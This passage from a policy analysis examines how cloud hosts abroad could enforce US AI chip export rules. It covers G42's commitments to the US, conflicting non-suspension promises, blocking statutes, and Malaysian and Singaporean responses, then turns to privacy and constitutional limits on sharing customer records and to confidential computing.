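BIS could avoid the delay by obtaining consent before any chips ship. Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East* reports that companies applying under the 2024 validated end-user scheme had to accept on-site inspections by US officials, and that their governments might have to give assurances too. BIS gave up that arrangement when it abolished the scheme in November 2026.

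An inspection may not settle whether chips have left a country unlawfully. US officials inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company, on site in June 2025, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Seventeen months later, amid allegations about the company's Malaysian arm, Malaysian officials were still checking with customs whether chips had left Malaysia unlawfully.

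### The UAE's bargain with Washington

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser. Microsoft took a seat on G42's board, and the two companies signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025) describes this as a contract between the companies that the US and UAE governments helped to negotiate. G42 must obey US export law and prevent diversion of Microsoft's technology. According to Microsoft, it must also screen its customers to exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee reviews compliance, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London rather than in Emirati courts.

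This agreement comes close to a full advance commitment because a named party can enforce it. Its weakness is that Microsoft owns part of G42, so any penalty would reduce the value of Microsoft's investment. Chavez also finds that the agreement appears to cover only the cloud systems Microsoft runs inside G42's buildings, not G42's other projects.

Nobody has published the text of the agreement, and accounts of it differ. The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Core42, G42's cloud division, said the UAE itself had signed it. If he is right, the United States may have a claim against the Emirati government, whereas on Chavez's account the claim belongs to Microsoft.

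Later arrangements added more promises.

| Arrangement | What was promised, and by whom | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance agreement, April 2024 | G42 to Microsoft: customer checks and protection against diversion | Company statements and press reports |
| US–UAE partnership, May 2025 | UAE to the US: compatible security rules and matching investment in American data centres; US to the UAE: access to chips | General terms; in October 2025 the two sides had not settled the detailed security conditions |
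| Chip approval, November 2025 | G42: to run the chips under its "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of security and compliance controls | G42's own description |
| Assurance framework, February 2026 | G42: to develop stronger controls over US chips | An announcement of intent and a US official's testimony |
| BIS rule on the UAE, July 2026 | US: licence-free chips for G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027 | The full rule |

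The May 2025 partnership accompanied plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus. Chavez reports that the UAE might receive up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, of which about 400,000 would go to American companies operating there. The other 100,000 would go to G42. This division matters for enforcement because the United States can give orders directly to the American companies. At the B300's rating, G42's chips would total 5.4 billion TPP, or 450 times the limit that the November 2026 rule sets for Chinese customers. Observers expected the licences to require logs, audits and US inspection rights.

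G42 had to promise investment as well as security to get its chips. In October 2025, Semafor reported, the United States approved exports to American companies in the UAE but not to G42, although G42 said its controls already exceeded the licence conditions. When approval came the next month, G42 (2025) said its Regulated Technology Environment had been approved under BIS guidelines and promised to match in the United States what it built in the UAE. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* confirms that BIS tied chip access to matching investment. A government may hesitate to enforce security promises if doing so puts the accompanying investment at risk.

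The 2026 assurance framework is the weakest of the five as a commitment. Combs (2026) reports in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that G42 announced "its intent to develop and implement" the framework. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, told a congressional committee that it was a voluntary pilot using cryptographic tracking and end-user verification. He said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was misusing G42's clusters. Neither statement identified an event that would oblige G42 to suspend a customer.

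The July 2026 rule has a clearer sanction because some of its approvals expire. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* explains that G42 and Core42 have approval for 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS, which would consider their compliance record among other factors. Eight American companies have approval without that deadline. The November rule kept the licence requirement for the UAE and, according to Holland & Knight, an exception for transactions involving only approved parties. That exception does not lift the separate worldwide limit on serving Chinese companies.

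BIS has not explained what becoming a US company would involve. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) considers incorporation in an American state, the sale of a majority stake, or a separate board for the most sensitive operations. The choice would affect how far American law reaches. A shell company in Delaware might change very little, while a sale to an American parent would let US authorities demand records and order cut-offs much as they can with Microsoft. Official inspections in Abu Dhabi would still need Emirati consent after such a sale.

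The deadline gives G42 a good reason to follow the rules until April 2027, but the United States may be unwilling to let the approval lapse, because the UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion of investment there and hosts American military bases. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), expects the ambiguity to last "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk". However, Core42 is expanding data centres in New York and Minneapolis, which gives American authorities assets to pursue if G42 breaks the rules.

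### Promises not to cut customers off

The United States asks hosts to suspend certain customers, but other governments ask for protection against suspension. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, and said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also said it would store copies of its code in Switzerland and arrange for European partners to keep services running if a court forced it to stop.

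Microsoft promised to resist a valid order and prepare a substitute for its service, which a company can do without breaking the law, but it did not promise to disobey the order. A European ministry might still lose its service for days or weeks during the handover.

Israel reportedly obtained much stronger terms in Project Nimbus, a contract of about $1.2 billion awarded to Google and Amazon in 2021. In October 2025 the *Guardian* and two Israeli publications reported, partly from leaked Israeli documents, that the contract forbids the companies to suspend or restrict the government's access, even if its use breaches their terms of service, and imposes financial penalties if they do. Both companies denied evading their legal obligations, and the full contract is not public. If the reports are accurate, Google and Amazon could not easily have disabled services for a unit of the Israeli defence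 ministry, as Microsoft did in September 2025.

The European Union is also pursuing alternatives to American hosts. The Commission announced its Cloud and AI Development Act in an action plan of April 2025, which aimed to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years and to secure European cloud capacity for the most critical uses. The Commission proposed the Act in June 2026, and it needs the approval of the European Parliament and member states. More European capacity would make an American cut-off less damaging, but it would not by itself free European hosts from US export law, because most of them would still use American chips.

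These protections respond to a reasonable fear, since a hospital or tax office cannot function if a foreign dispute stops its computers. But a clause that forbids every suspension also protects those who violate the compute-use rules.

### When a host has promised both

A hosting company can make incompatible promises because different people negotiate them. Its compliance staff may agree to enforcement terms in order to buy chips, while its sales staff promise uninterrupted service to win a government contract. The company may not notice the conflict until someone asks it to suspend the service.

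G42 may face conflicting demands from its client governments and Washington. G42 (2026) announced a "Digital Embassies" programme in January, under which a client government's own law would govern its data and systems even if they ran in another country. The framework that Helberg said would give American policymakers total transparency followed a month later. If a client government forbade G42 to reveal which ministries use its chips, G42 could not satisfy both the client and Washington unless the two had agreed in advance on a short list of facts that G42 may disclose. Core42 would probably have to resolve the conflict, because it is supposed to implement the client governments' controls.

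A hypothetical host, Halden Compute, illustrates which of two conflicting promises a provider is likely to keep. Halden has promised its host state's ministry to limit service to any customer that provides more than 12 million TPP to or for a Chinese company. It has deposited a $60 million bond, and audits have a 50% chance of exposing a violation that it ignores. Halden then rents 2,000 H100s to a neighbouring country's research agency. Because the agency worries about political pressure, Halden agrees to pay it $40 million if it ever reduces the agency's service without a final court judgment.

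A year later the agency lets a Chinese contractor train a model on the chips, which have an aggregate TPP of 31.7 million. Halden's first promise requires it to cut the agency to 757 chips within six days, but its second promise forbids any cut. If Halden makes the cut, the agency will notice at once and claim the full $40 million penalty. If Halden does nothing, it has a 50% chance of losing its $60 million bond, an expected loss of $30 million. Halden therefore leaves the chips running, even though the bond is larger than the penalty.

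A provider's promise not to cut off a customer can outweigh its promise to enforce the rules even if breaking it carries a smaller penalty, because the customer always notices a cut-off but the regulator may not notice a failure to act. In this case, enforcement would be cheaper for the provider only if the regulator had more than a two-thirds chance of discovering that failure.

The ministry could have prevented the conflict by requiring Halden to include the same exception in every customer contract. Even Microsoft's milder promise to go to court needs careful drafting. Halden could suspend service first and challenge the order afterwards, but if the customer's contract requires full service until the case ends, a customer that is breaking the rules gets months to finish training.

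### Laws that forbid compliance

Some states make it illegal to obey certain foreign laws. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with the US laws listed in its annex, which concern Cuba and Iran. It also lets people harmed by those laws recover damages. The annex doesn't include US chip controls, so a European host can currently suspend a Chinese tenant under those controls without breaching the statute. The Commission can add further laws to the annex.

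A German case shows how the statute could affect a host. Telekom Deutschland ended its telephone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank, after the United States restored sanctions in 2018. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may end such a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that the company was obeying a listed US law, it has to prove otherwise. A national court must also consider whether reversing the termination would impose disproportionate losses on the company.

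The ruling creates an awkward incentive against explicit advance commitments. A host that doesn't give its reasons for suspending a customer has some protection, but one that has promised to suspend customers whenever US law requires it has given the customer evidence that it acted to comply with that law. If the EU ever listed the chip controls, defining the trigger by the customer's ownership and capacity would be safer than defining it by US law, though a judge could still look behind the wording.

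China's blocking rules fit the November 2026 controls more closely. Since January 2021, its commerce ministry has been able to forbid compliance with foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in third countries. Such business includes renting chips in Malaysia. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 also lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign restrictions against them.

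A Malaysian host without assets or customers in China could probably ignore a Chinese judgment, but a Chinese-owned cloud company with a data centre in Johor could not. If Beijing ordered that company not to limit its Chinese tenants, the company would break Chinese law by limiting them and lose access to American chips by continuing to serve them. It therefore cannot make a believable promise to either government.

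### How Singapore, Malaysia and China responded

Singapore has separated the three powers fairly clearly. After the November rule appeared, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that his government could help US authorities carry out checks in Singapore. He also said that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against businesses that break Singapore's laws or use the country to evade those controls. According to HeadTopics, he claimed that the government knows exactly how data centres in Singapore use their advanced chips. Singapore and the United States agreed to discuss practical arrangements for continued access.

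Singapore therefore offers inspection by consent, and perhaps records, but has made no general promise to order a cut-off whenever BIS wants one. It also has grounds to complain about US cooperation. In the Megaspeed case, Singaporean authorities said they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

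Malaysia has left more to its data centre operators, allowing them to enforce American chip rules without requiring them to. "Whoever is willing to comply, comply, then you can buy the chip," its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. He added that the government would inform all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington sent official details.

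After the United States blacklisted several firms in the region, Malaysia pledged to tell data centre operators not to host them, lease space to them or serve them, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Unlisted Chinese customers are much harder to find, because Malaysian rules do not require data centres to reveal their end users. Industry sources estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Just a tenth of that half, or 70 megawatts, could power about 50,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each.

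Malaysia has started to collect more information. Since July 2025 it has required permits for US AI chips that leave the country, and The Vanguard USA reports that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those disclosures would help an auditor count chips, but would not identify tenants. Johari has also asked Washington for the names of Malaysian importers. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS already holds quantities and end users from licence applications and export filings, so sharing a list would be an easy first step.

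Malaysia has trade reasons to please both the United States and China. It exported goods worth RM233 billion to the United States in 2025, while China accounted for 17.7% of its total trade. Its trade agreement with the United States has an article on aligning with American export controls, but Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* reports that the government will conduct its own review under Malaysian law. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has also rejected restrictions on Chinese and other foreign companies that want to make chips in Malaysia for their own markets, according to Lowyat.NET's *Anwar*. Johari added that chips from outside the United States remain unaffected.

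China rejected the rule, and its foreign ministry called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, but also called for talks. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* notes that a trade truce between the two countries was due to expire in January 2027.

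Beijing has a lot at stake. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). China also has strong leverage, since American manufacturers need its critical minerals. Washington may therefore trade the rule away in a wider settlement, in which case a host that had already expelled its Chinese tenants would have lost their business for nothing.

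The US Bureau of Industry and Security can respond to uncooperative host states by extending to them the licence requirement for the five listed countries. The Commerce Secretary must first designate each additional country, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The requirement would affect every host in a designated country that wants American chips, whatever its own record, so compliant hosts have a reason to press their government to cooperate. But they may also decide that careful checks are pointless if they can lose their supplies because of another host's evasion.

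### Advance consent at sea

States have already agreed in advance to let another country check on private companies under their authority. In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and related goods. A ship on the high seas is normally subject only to the state whose flag it flies, so foreign navies usually need that state's permission to board. Without an agreement already in place, getting permission could take longer than the voyage.

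The United States signed boarding agreements with eleven states, including Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, which register a large share of the world's merchant ships. Under the Liberian agreement, American officials who suspect a ship send Liberia a request with their evidence. Liberia can agree, refuse, inspect the ship itself or ask for more information. If it doesn't respond within two hours of acknowledging the request, the United States may treat the silence as consent and board. The agreement with the Marshall Islands allows four hours. Not all the agreements let the United States treat silence as consent.

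Even after a ship has been boarded and searched, the flag state keeps the primary right to decide what happens to the vessel, cargo and crew, though it may waive that right. A data centre agreement could similarly provide for quick consent to a check and leave whether to cut off the customer as a separate decision.

Treating a state's silence as consent would have to work differently for data centres than for ships. A navy can act on that consent because its sailors are alongside the ship, but BIS has no officers outside a data centre in Thailand, and no government is likely to let foreign agents enter one by force. It would make more sense for silence to remove a legal obstacle to action by the cloud provider. If the host state did not object within two days, for example, the provider could release agreed records and freeze the customer's capacity, and local law would protect it from being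 sued for doing so.

Host states also have more to lose than ship registries. A registry earns fees from a vessel that may never visit its ports, whereas Malaysia, for example, approved data centre and cloud projects worth RM123.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A data centre may also serve ministries, banks and hospitals alongside the customer under suspicion, so a careless search could expose secrets or interrupt services unrelated to the violation. Host states will want narrow requests, compensation for mistakes and the same rights in return.

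Even a host state's valid consent may not be enough to enforce the rules. In 2011 the US Navy followed the *Light*, a Belize-flagged ship that it suspected of carrying missile technology from North Korea to Myanmar. Belize gave permission to board, but the captain refused, and the Americans did not board by force. The ship eventually turned back. A similar delay could give a customer enough time to finish training a model.

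### Agreements among many states

Bilateral agreements do not cover countries that have not signed them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system that could stop training runs above a set limit. It would combine restrictions built into chips, a registry that traces chips and users, and export and production controls. The paper uses the nuclear non-proliferation system and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models, but does not assume that the political will exists. Some of the proposed measures, such as fining data centres and seizing illicit chips, also require the cooperation of the state where the chips are.

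In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine what might persuade states to take part. A state may refuse to limit its own AI work if it can't tell whether its rivals are cheating, so reliable checks remove one reason to stay out. Checks could also replace bans on selling chips to whole countries. That would raise American companies' revenue and presumably improve access to chips for a host state that joined. The paper stresses confidentiality because states are unlikely to accept inspectors who might steal their models. To prevent abuse, it suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action carried out through the verification technology.

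Baker and colleagues divide the checking into two tasks. Verifiers have to confirm that declared uses of chips comply with the rules, and they have to establish that nobody is using chips without declaring it. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that record data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
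- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The technical methods need much more development, and until then a determined state could probably evade them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

Their scope is the use of thousands of chips for several months. The November 2026 rule starts at 758 H100s, so a treaty with their scope would not cover many hosts that BIS already regulates. Concentrating the treaty on the largest sites would make sense, because violations matter most there and records are easiest to compare with power use.

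Attributing a violation to a government is harder than detecting it. The host's records should identify the customer behind a declared job that breaks the rules, but if 5,000 chips are unaccounted for, the host can blame a reseller and its government can claim it knew nothing. Under the usual rules of state responsibility, a company's conduct is attributed to the state only in limited cases, such as when the state directs it. State ownership alone is not enough, which would matter in a dispute over a company like G42.

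Baker and colleagues point to a practical answer from nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement can include a presumption that a party refusing to cooperate is hiding a violation, or it can make the refusal itself a violation. The inspecting states would then have to prove only that the host state blocked a visit or failed to provide records by the deadline. The rule needs an exception for states with real security objections, perhaps allowing them to admit inspectors from a neutral country instead. Otherwise, governments will see the rule as permission to search without specific grounds for suspicion.

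Another route is the duty of due diligence under international law, which in some circumstances requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states from its territory. *From Compute to Coercion* proposes that states could meet this duty by requiring cloud providers to identify customers, keep records, report to authorities and make targeted suspensions. These requirements would increase with the severity of the harm and the provider's control over the infrastructure. The paper does not claim that providers owe a general duty under international law. Under its proposal, other states could fault a host state for failing to act on a known risk without having to prove that it ordered the violation, but they would still have to show that the duty applied.

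### Hosts in countries that stay out

Some states will refuse to join, and some hosts in cooperative states will avoid the rules by using other chips. A Malaysian company that rents out Chinese-made processors may have no obligations to American suppliers. BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach US export law, because the agency presumed the chips contained or depended on US technology, but a company that buys nothing from America has little reason to worry about that warning.

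Denying new chips to uncommitted hosts works slowly because their existing chips keep running. A customer suspended by a committed host can move to an uncommitted one immediately, provided the committed host hasn't frozen the customer's files and a single uncommitted host has enough linked chips to spare. Hosts without new supplies become less attractive as their chips age and frontier models need more compute, but that may take several years.

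Governments can act sooner by regulating cloud customers. They can forbid companies under their jurisdiction to train large models with hosts that have not made the commitments, and require anyone selling a model in their market to show where it was trained. The EU's AI Act already applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU even if the developer is elsewhere. If the EU also required proof of where a model was trained, developers that want European customers would have a reason to choose a host that can vouch for its records, but military laboratories and companies that sell only in their home markets would not.

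Outsiders can watch a large uncommitted site without the host state's consent. Satellite images may show new buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and intelligence agencies may learn who rents the chips. This evidence can justify an export ban or sanctions, but it will seldom be precise enough to prove what a particular customer trained, and governments may be unwilling to reveal how they obtained it.

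## Commercial confidentiality and customer privacy

An auditor who checks a host's figures, or an examiner who decides whether two tenants belong to one group, has to see records about the host's customers. Some of those records would help a rival, some contain personal details, and the law limits who may receive them. A host can usually share enough information to enforce limits on capacity or total operations. Enforcing rules about how a customer trained a model, or what the model can do, requires much more sensitive information.

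### What each kind of record reveals

Heim and colleagues group the data a host could collect by how close it comes to the customer's work. The table adapts their grouping and lists the most commercially sensitive information last.

| Information | Rules a host can enforce with it | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, owners, payment details | Bans on listed customers; tests based on where a parent company has its headquarters | Who the investors and clients are |
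| Chips and hours billed | Limits on capacity; a ceiling on total operations | The size and timing of projects |
| Hardware readings, such as power and memory use | Limits on training; closer estimates of total operations | When a run starts, stalls or ends, and how efficient it is |
| Network addresses and traffic volumes | Checks for runs split among sites | Partners, other sites, growth in users |
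| Code and training settings | Rules on training methods; checks that the customer ran required tests | Methods that took years to develop |
| Training data | Limits on, for example, biological data | Trade secrets and other people's personal data |
| Model weights | Rules on what a particular model can do | The finished product |

The order is only rough, since a defence contractor might guard its client list more closely than its power readings. Hosts generally cannot see customers' code, training data or weights. In CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a group of technology trade associations told the Commerce Department that hosts lack ready access to customers' training practices.

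Billing totals look harmless but can reveal a developer's plans. Suppose a rival learns that a developer rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days, enough for about 3.1 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation. A rule of thumb that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 pairs each parameter with about 20 tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model with N parameters needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, so

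N = √(3.1 × 10^25 ÷ 120) ≈ 5.1 × 10^11.

The rival would guess that the model had about 510 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. That could be far off, because many developers now train smaller models on more data or use only part of the model for each token. The rental dates are more reliable. If the rental ends in June, a new model may well appear in the following months. Later, a steady rise in the number of chips serving the model would show how quickly its sales were growing.

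A host can reveal less by reporting only whether a customer has passed 10^25 operations, or by sending quarterly totals instead of daily logs. Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts could report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Reporting only on suspicion protects customers best, but the host could overlook a large customer's violation, so an outside auditor should see the figures that the government does not.

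A cloud provider can learn something about how a customer uses its services without reading the customer's files, as Microsoft did when it reviewed the Israeli defence ministry's account in 2025. Its business records contained evidence that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, but not that the stored files were recordings of phone calls. That information came from the *Guardian*'s sources, and Microsoft's president acknowledged that the company could not access it because of its privacy commitments. A limit on capacity is easier to enforce from business records, because using more chips than allowed is itself the violation.

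### Hosts that compete with their customers

Google sells its own AI models and also rents computing power to Anthropic, so it already knows how many chips Anthropic rents from it. Through its compliance duties, a host in this position could also learn what its customer is training and who finances it. Because the November 2026 rule covers computing done "for" a Chinese company, a host might also ask for the names of its customer's clients. A host that sells its own AI services could use that list to approach those clients.

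One remedy is to give compliance work to separate staff, as banks separate employees who advise on mergers from those who trade shares. The compliance staff would not share customers' answers with the sales or research departments, and their pay would not depend on either department. The separation cannot be complete, because the people who plan data centres have to know how much capacity each large customer will need.

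A contract can also forbid the host from using compliance information for anything except enforcing the rule, and require it to delete the information after a fixed period. Misuse is hard to prove, since a rival that releases a similar product first may have had the same idea independently. Logs of who opened each file would help prove it. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids large "gatekeeper" platforms from using business customers' non-public data to compete with those customers, but it applies to a cloud service only if the European Commission has designated that service.

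An outside auditor offers better protection for the most sensitive facts. The customer tells the auditor, but not the host, how large its model and training data are. The auditor compares this with the host's count of operations and tells the host only whether the figures match. Holding this information makes the auditor an attractive target for spies, so it should keep as little of it as possible and should not work for competing developers.

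A host that owns part of a developer may collude with it rather than spy on it. Heim and colleagues say such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" because both gain from rapid progress. They suggest whistleblower schemes and rules that keep hosts sufficiently independent of their customers. An auditor can guard against both collusion and spying if it receives the raw records, not just the host's summary.

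### American law on giving records to the government

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that offer storage or computer processing to the public from giving customer records to US government agencies, except in listed circumstances. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in its *Comments on Commerce Dept. KYC NPRM* (2024) that the 2024 draft rule on cloud providers did not account for this law, which usually covers them.

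What an agency needs depends on how revealing the records are:

- A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address, means of payment, network addresses, session times and type of service.
- Other records about the customer, which probably include detailed chip usage, require a court order supported by specific facts relevant to a criminal investigation.
- The contents of files generally require a warrant.

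Routine reports on every large customer do not fit this scheme, because the host would send them before anyone suspected a crime. The Act lets a host volunteer records in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but a customer exceeding 12 million TPP is not in itself such an emergency. Congress could add an exception for compute reports, as it has for reports of child sexual abuse material.

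The restriction on disclosing records other than file contents applies only when the recipient is an American federal, state or local agency. A host may give the same records to a chip supplier or a private examiner, which gives commitments made to private parties a legal advantage. That advantage would shrink if BIS told suppliers to collect the records and pass them on, since customers could then argue that the suppliers were acting for the government.

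### Searches and compelled speech

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally restrict private companies, but courts may treat a company that searches mainly to help the government as a government agent. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that a law forcing hosts to inspect customers' data could make the hosts government agents in this sense.

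Lu compares hosts to technology companies that search for child sexual abuse material. Courts have accepted that Facebook and Microsoft had their own business reasons to look for it. In a case about Google, an appeals court stressed that the law required the company to report material it found but did not require it to search. Lu thinks the 2024 draft rule was similar, because it required hosts to report only the training they knew about. A duty to inspect training data would be harder to defend, since hosts do not inspect it now and design their systems to prevent inspection. By the same reasoning, a host that promised a US agency to search customers' files in return for federal land would struggle to show that it had its own reasons for searching.

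A search also has to intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypted cloud data to the contents of a locked container. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which does not stop the government from translating what it lawfully obtains. Lu replies that an encryption key, unlike a foreign language, keeps others out. She also points to later Supreme Court decisions that gave digital data more protection, including a 2018 ruling on phone location records. The courts have not settled whether there is a reasonable expectation of privacy in encrypted cloud data.

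The government's best reply is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied it to the telephone numbers a suspect had dialled, because the phone company recorded them for its own business. A host likewise needs chip-hours, payment details and IP addresses to run its service and bill customers. Lu accepts that the doctrine probably covers such records, though not encrypted files. The constitutional objection to collecting the information needed for capacity limits is therefore weak.

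Hardware readings are harder to classify. A host measures power for its own purposes, but a classifier can infer from the measurements what the customer's machines are doing. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house when they pointed a thermal imager at it from the street. The decision relied heavily on the special protection of the home, so it may not help a company that uses a data centre. The Fourth Amendment also does not generally protect foreign companies' property abroad, so few of the Chinese customers that the November rule targets could use any of these arguments, which matter mainly for American developers.

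Hosts could also object under the First Amendment, which protects them against being forced to speak. Courts readily uphold duties to disclose plain commercial facts, such as how many chips a customer rented. Lu expects closer scrutiny if hosts have to judge whether a model could help hackers, because that is partly a matter of opinion. She also argues that forcing a host to write software that defeats its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to unlock an attacker's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in before the courts resolved the dispute. Her argument about software is the least certain part of her case, since some scholars think software that only performs a function is not speech.

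A cloud provider that voluntarily signs a commitment has little ground to claim that the government compelled its speech, but it cannot waive its customers' rights.

### European safeguards

Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, protects non-personal data held in the EU against foreign governments. Cloud providers must take technical, organisational and legal steps to prevent access that would conflict with EU or national law. Suppose BIS orders an American cloud company to hand over a German developer's usage records from a data centre in Frankfurt, and doing so might breach German trade-secret law. The company may comply if an international agreement covers the request. Without an agreement, the American legal system has to meet several conditions:

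- It requires orders to be specific and proportionate and to give reasons.
- It lets the company challenge the order in court.
- It allows the court to consider interests that EU or national law protects.

Even then, the company may hand over only the minimum necessary. It must tell the customer first, unless secrecy is needed for law enforcement. An order for one suspect's records from a stated month could meet these conditions, but a standing demand for monthly reports on every large customer probably could not.

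The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the names and birth dates of a customer's directors because they are personal data. It lets companies process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one imposed by EU or member-state law. A European host that checks directors only because of a US rule therefore needs another justification, such as its legitimate business interests.

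Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts could report to the allied government where the customer is based, which would then share agreed information with the United States. This fits European law better than reporting directly to the United States, but it also lets the allied government delay or refuse to share the information.

### What a customer's consent can cure

Customers can remove several of these obstacles by consenting to disclosure in their contracts. The Stored Communications Act expressly allows it with the customer's consent. Consent should also settle most trade-secret objections in Europe, because the owner of a secret may choose to share it.

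Consent is less dependable under the Fourth Amendment. One American court held that a user of Microsoft's OneDrive storage had agreed to a search by accepting terms that let Microsoft examine and disclose files to enforce its rules. An appeals court, however, found that customers could still expect privacy in their email even though the provider's terms allowed it some access. A third court distinguished a policy that mentioned law enforcement only in passing from one in which the provider clearly promised active help. Lu finds that none of the three largest American cloud providers states in its terms that it will monitor customers' content for law enforcement.

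A well-drafted commitment can give customers clearer notice of disclosure than ordinary terms of service. A company that rents thousands of chips usually negotiates its contract through lawyers, so it cannot plausibly claim that it was unaware of the terms. The contract should name the records, the people who may receive them and the event that permits disclosure.

But a customer cannot consent for everyone else whose information it holds, such as patients whose medical records are in its training data. Its own consent may also not be fully voluntary. If the government requires every host to include the same clause, a developer must accept it or go without chips, and could argue that the government has forced it to give up a constitutional right. If the customer later withdraws its consent, the contract can let the host suspend service, which enforces the rule without forcing further disclosure.

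### The privacy objection

Some critics think that customer checks by cloud companies conflict in principle with privacy law and other regulation, a view for which Goemans and colleagues cite ITIF's 2024 comments. The objection was strong against the 2024 draft rule, which would have made hosts verify every foreign customer, even someone renting one cheap server for a website. Hosts would have built up large files of identity details that hackers would want to steal.

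The usual reply is that a high threshold limits the checks to very large users. Heim and colleagues restrict their proposal to computing on the scale of frontier AI and do not defend the broader checks in the draft. If a company spends tens of millions of dollars on computing, it also seems reasonable to ask its directors the sort of questions a bank would ask.

That is convincing for frontier developers but less so for the November 2026 rule. Renting 758 H100s, the rule's limit, costs about $13 million a year at $2 per chip-hour, which many ordinary companies could afford. A host also has to examine smaller accounts to find large customers that have split themselves across several, although it could ignore accounts with only a few chips. A threshold reduces the number of people affected but doesn't settle whether a disclosure is lawful, because the Stored Communications Act protects large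 customers too.

Monitoring what customers do with AI models is more intrusive. Goemans and colleagues describe a system in which a host might inspect particular logs only if a classifier flagged dangerous content and the customer's compute use suddenly increased. The host would not inspect them if the activity fitted a verified customer's legitimate work. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let customers prove specific facts without revealing their data.

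### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and while it travels, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Whoever controls the machine could copy it then. Confidential computing prevents this by processing the data in a protected part of the chip, called a trusted execution environment:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip and publishes a certificate with which outsiders can check its signatures.
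2. When the host starts the customer's software, the chip calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs it.
3. The customer checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the software it expected.
4. If both are correct, the customer sends the key to its data through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area.
5. The chip decrypts the data and works on it there, and encrypts whatever leaves.

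The host's administrators see only encrypted data, so they cannot produce the files even under a court order. The host also loses some technical information. Nvidia's H100, for example, switches off its performance counters in confidential computing mode because they could leak details of the computation. The host can still count chips, bill for hours and measure power from outside, so it can still enforce capacity limits.

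Customers can use the same signatures to prove facts about their work. Suppose a rule forbids training on certain biological data. The regulator and the customer agree on a checking program and record its hash. The customer runs the program over its training data inside the protected area, and the chip signs the answer "none found" together with the program's hash. The regulator learns that the agreed program gave this answer, but never sees the data. However, the customer could check one set of data and train on another, so the program also has to link the checked data to the training run. Researchers have done much less work on that step.

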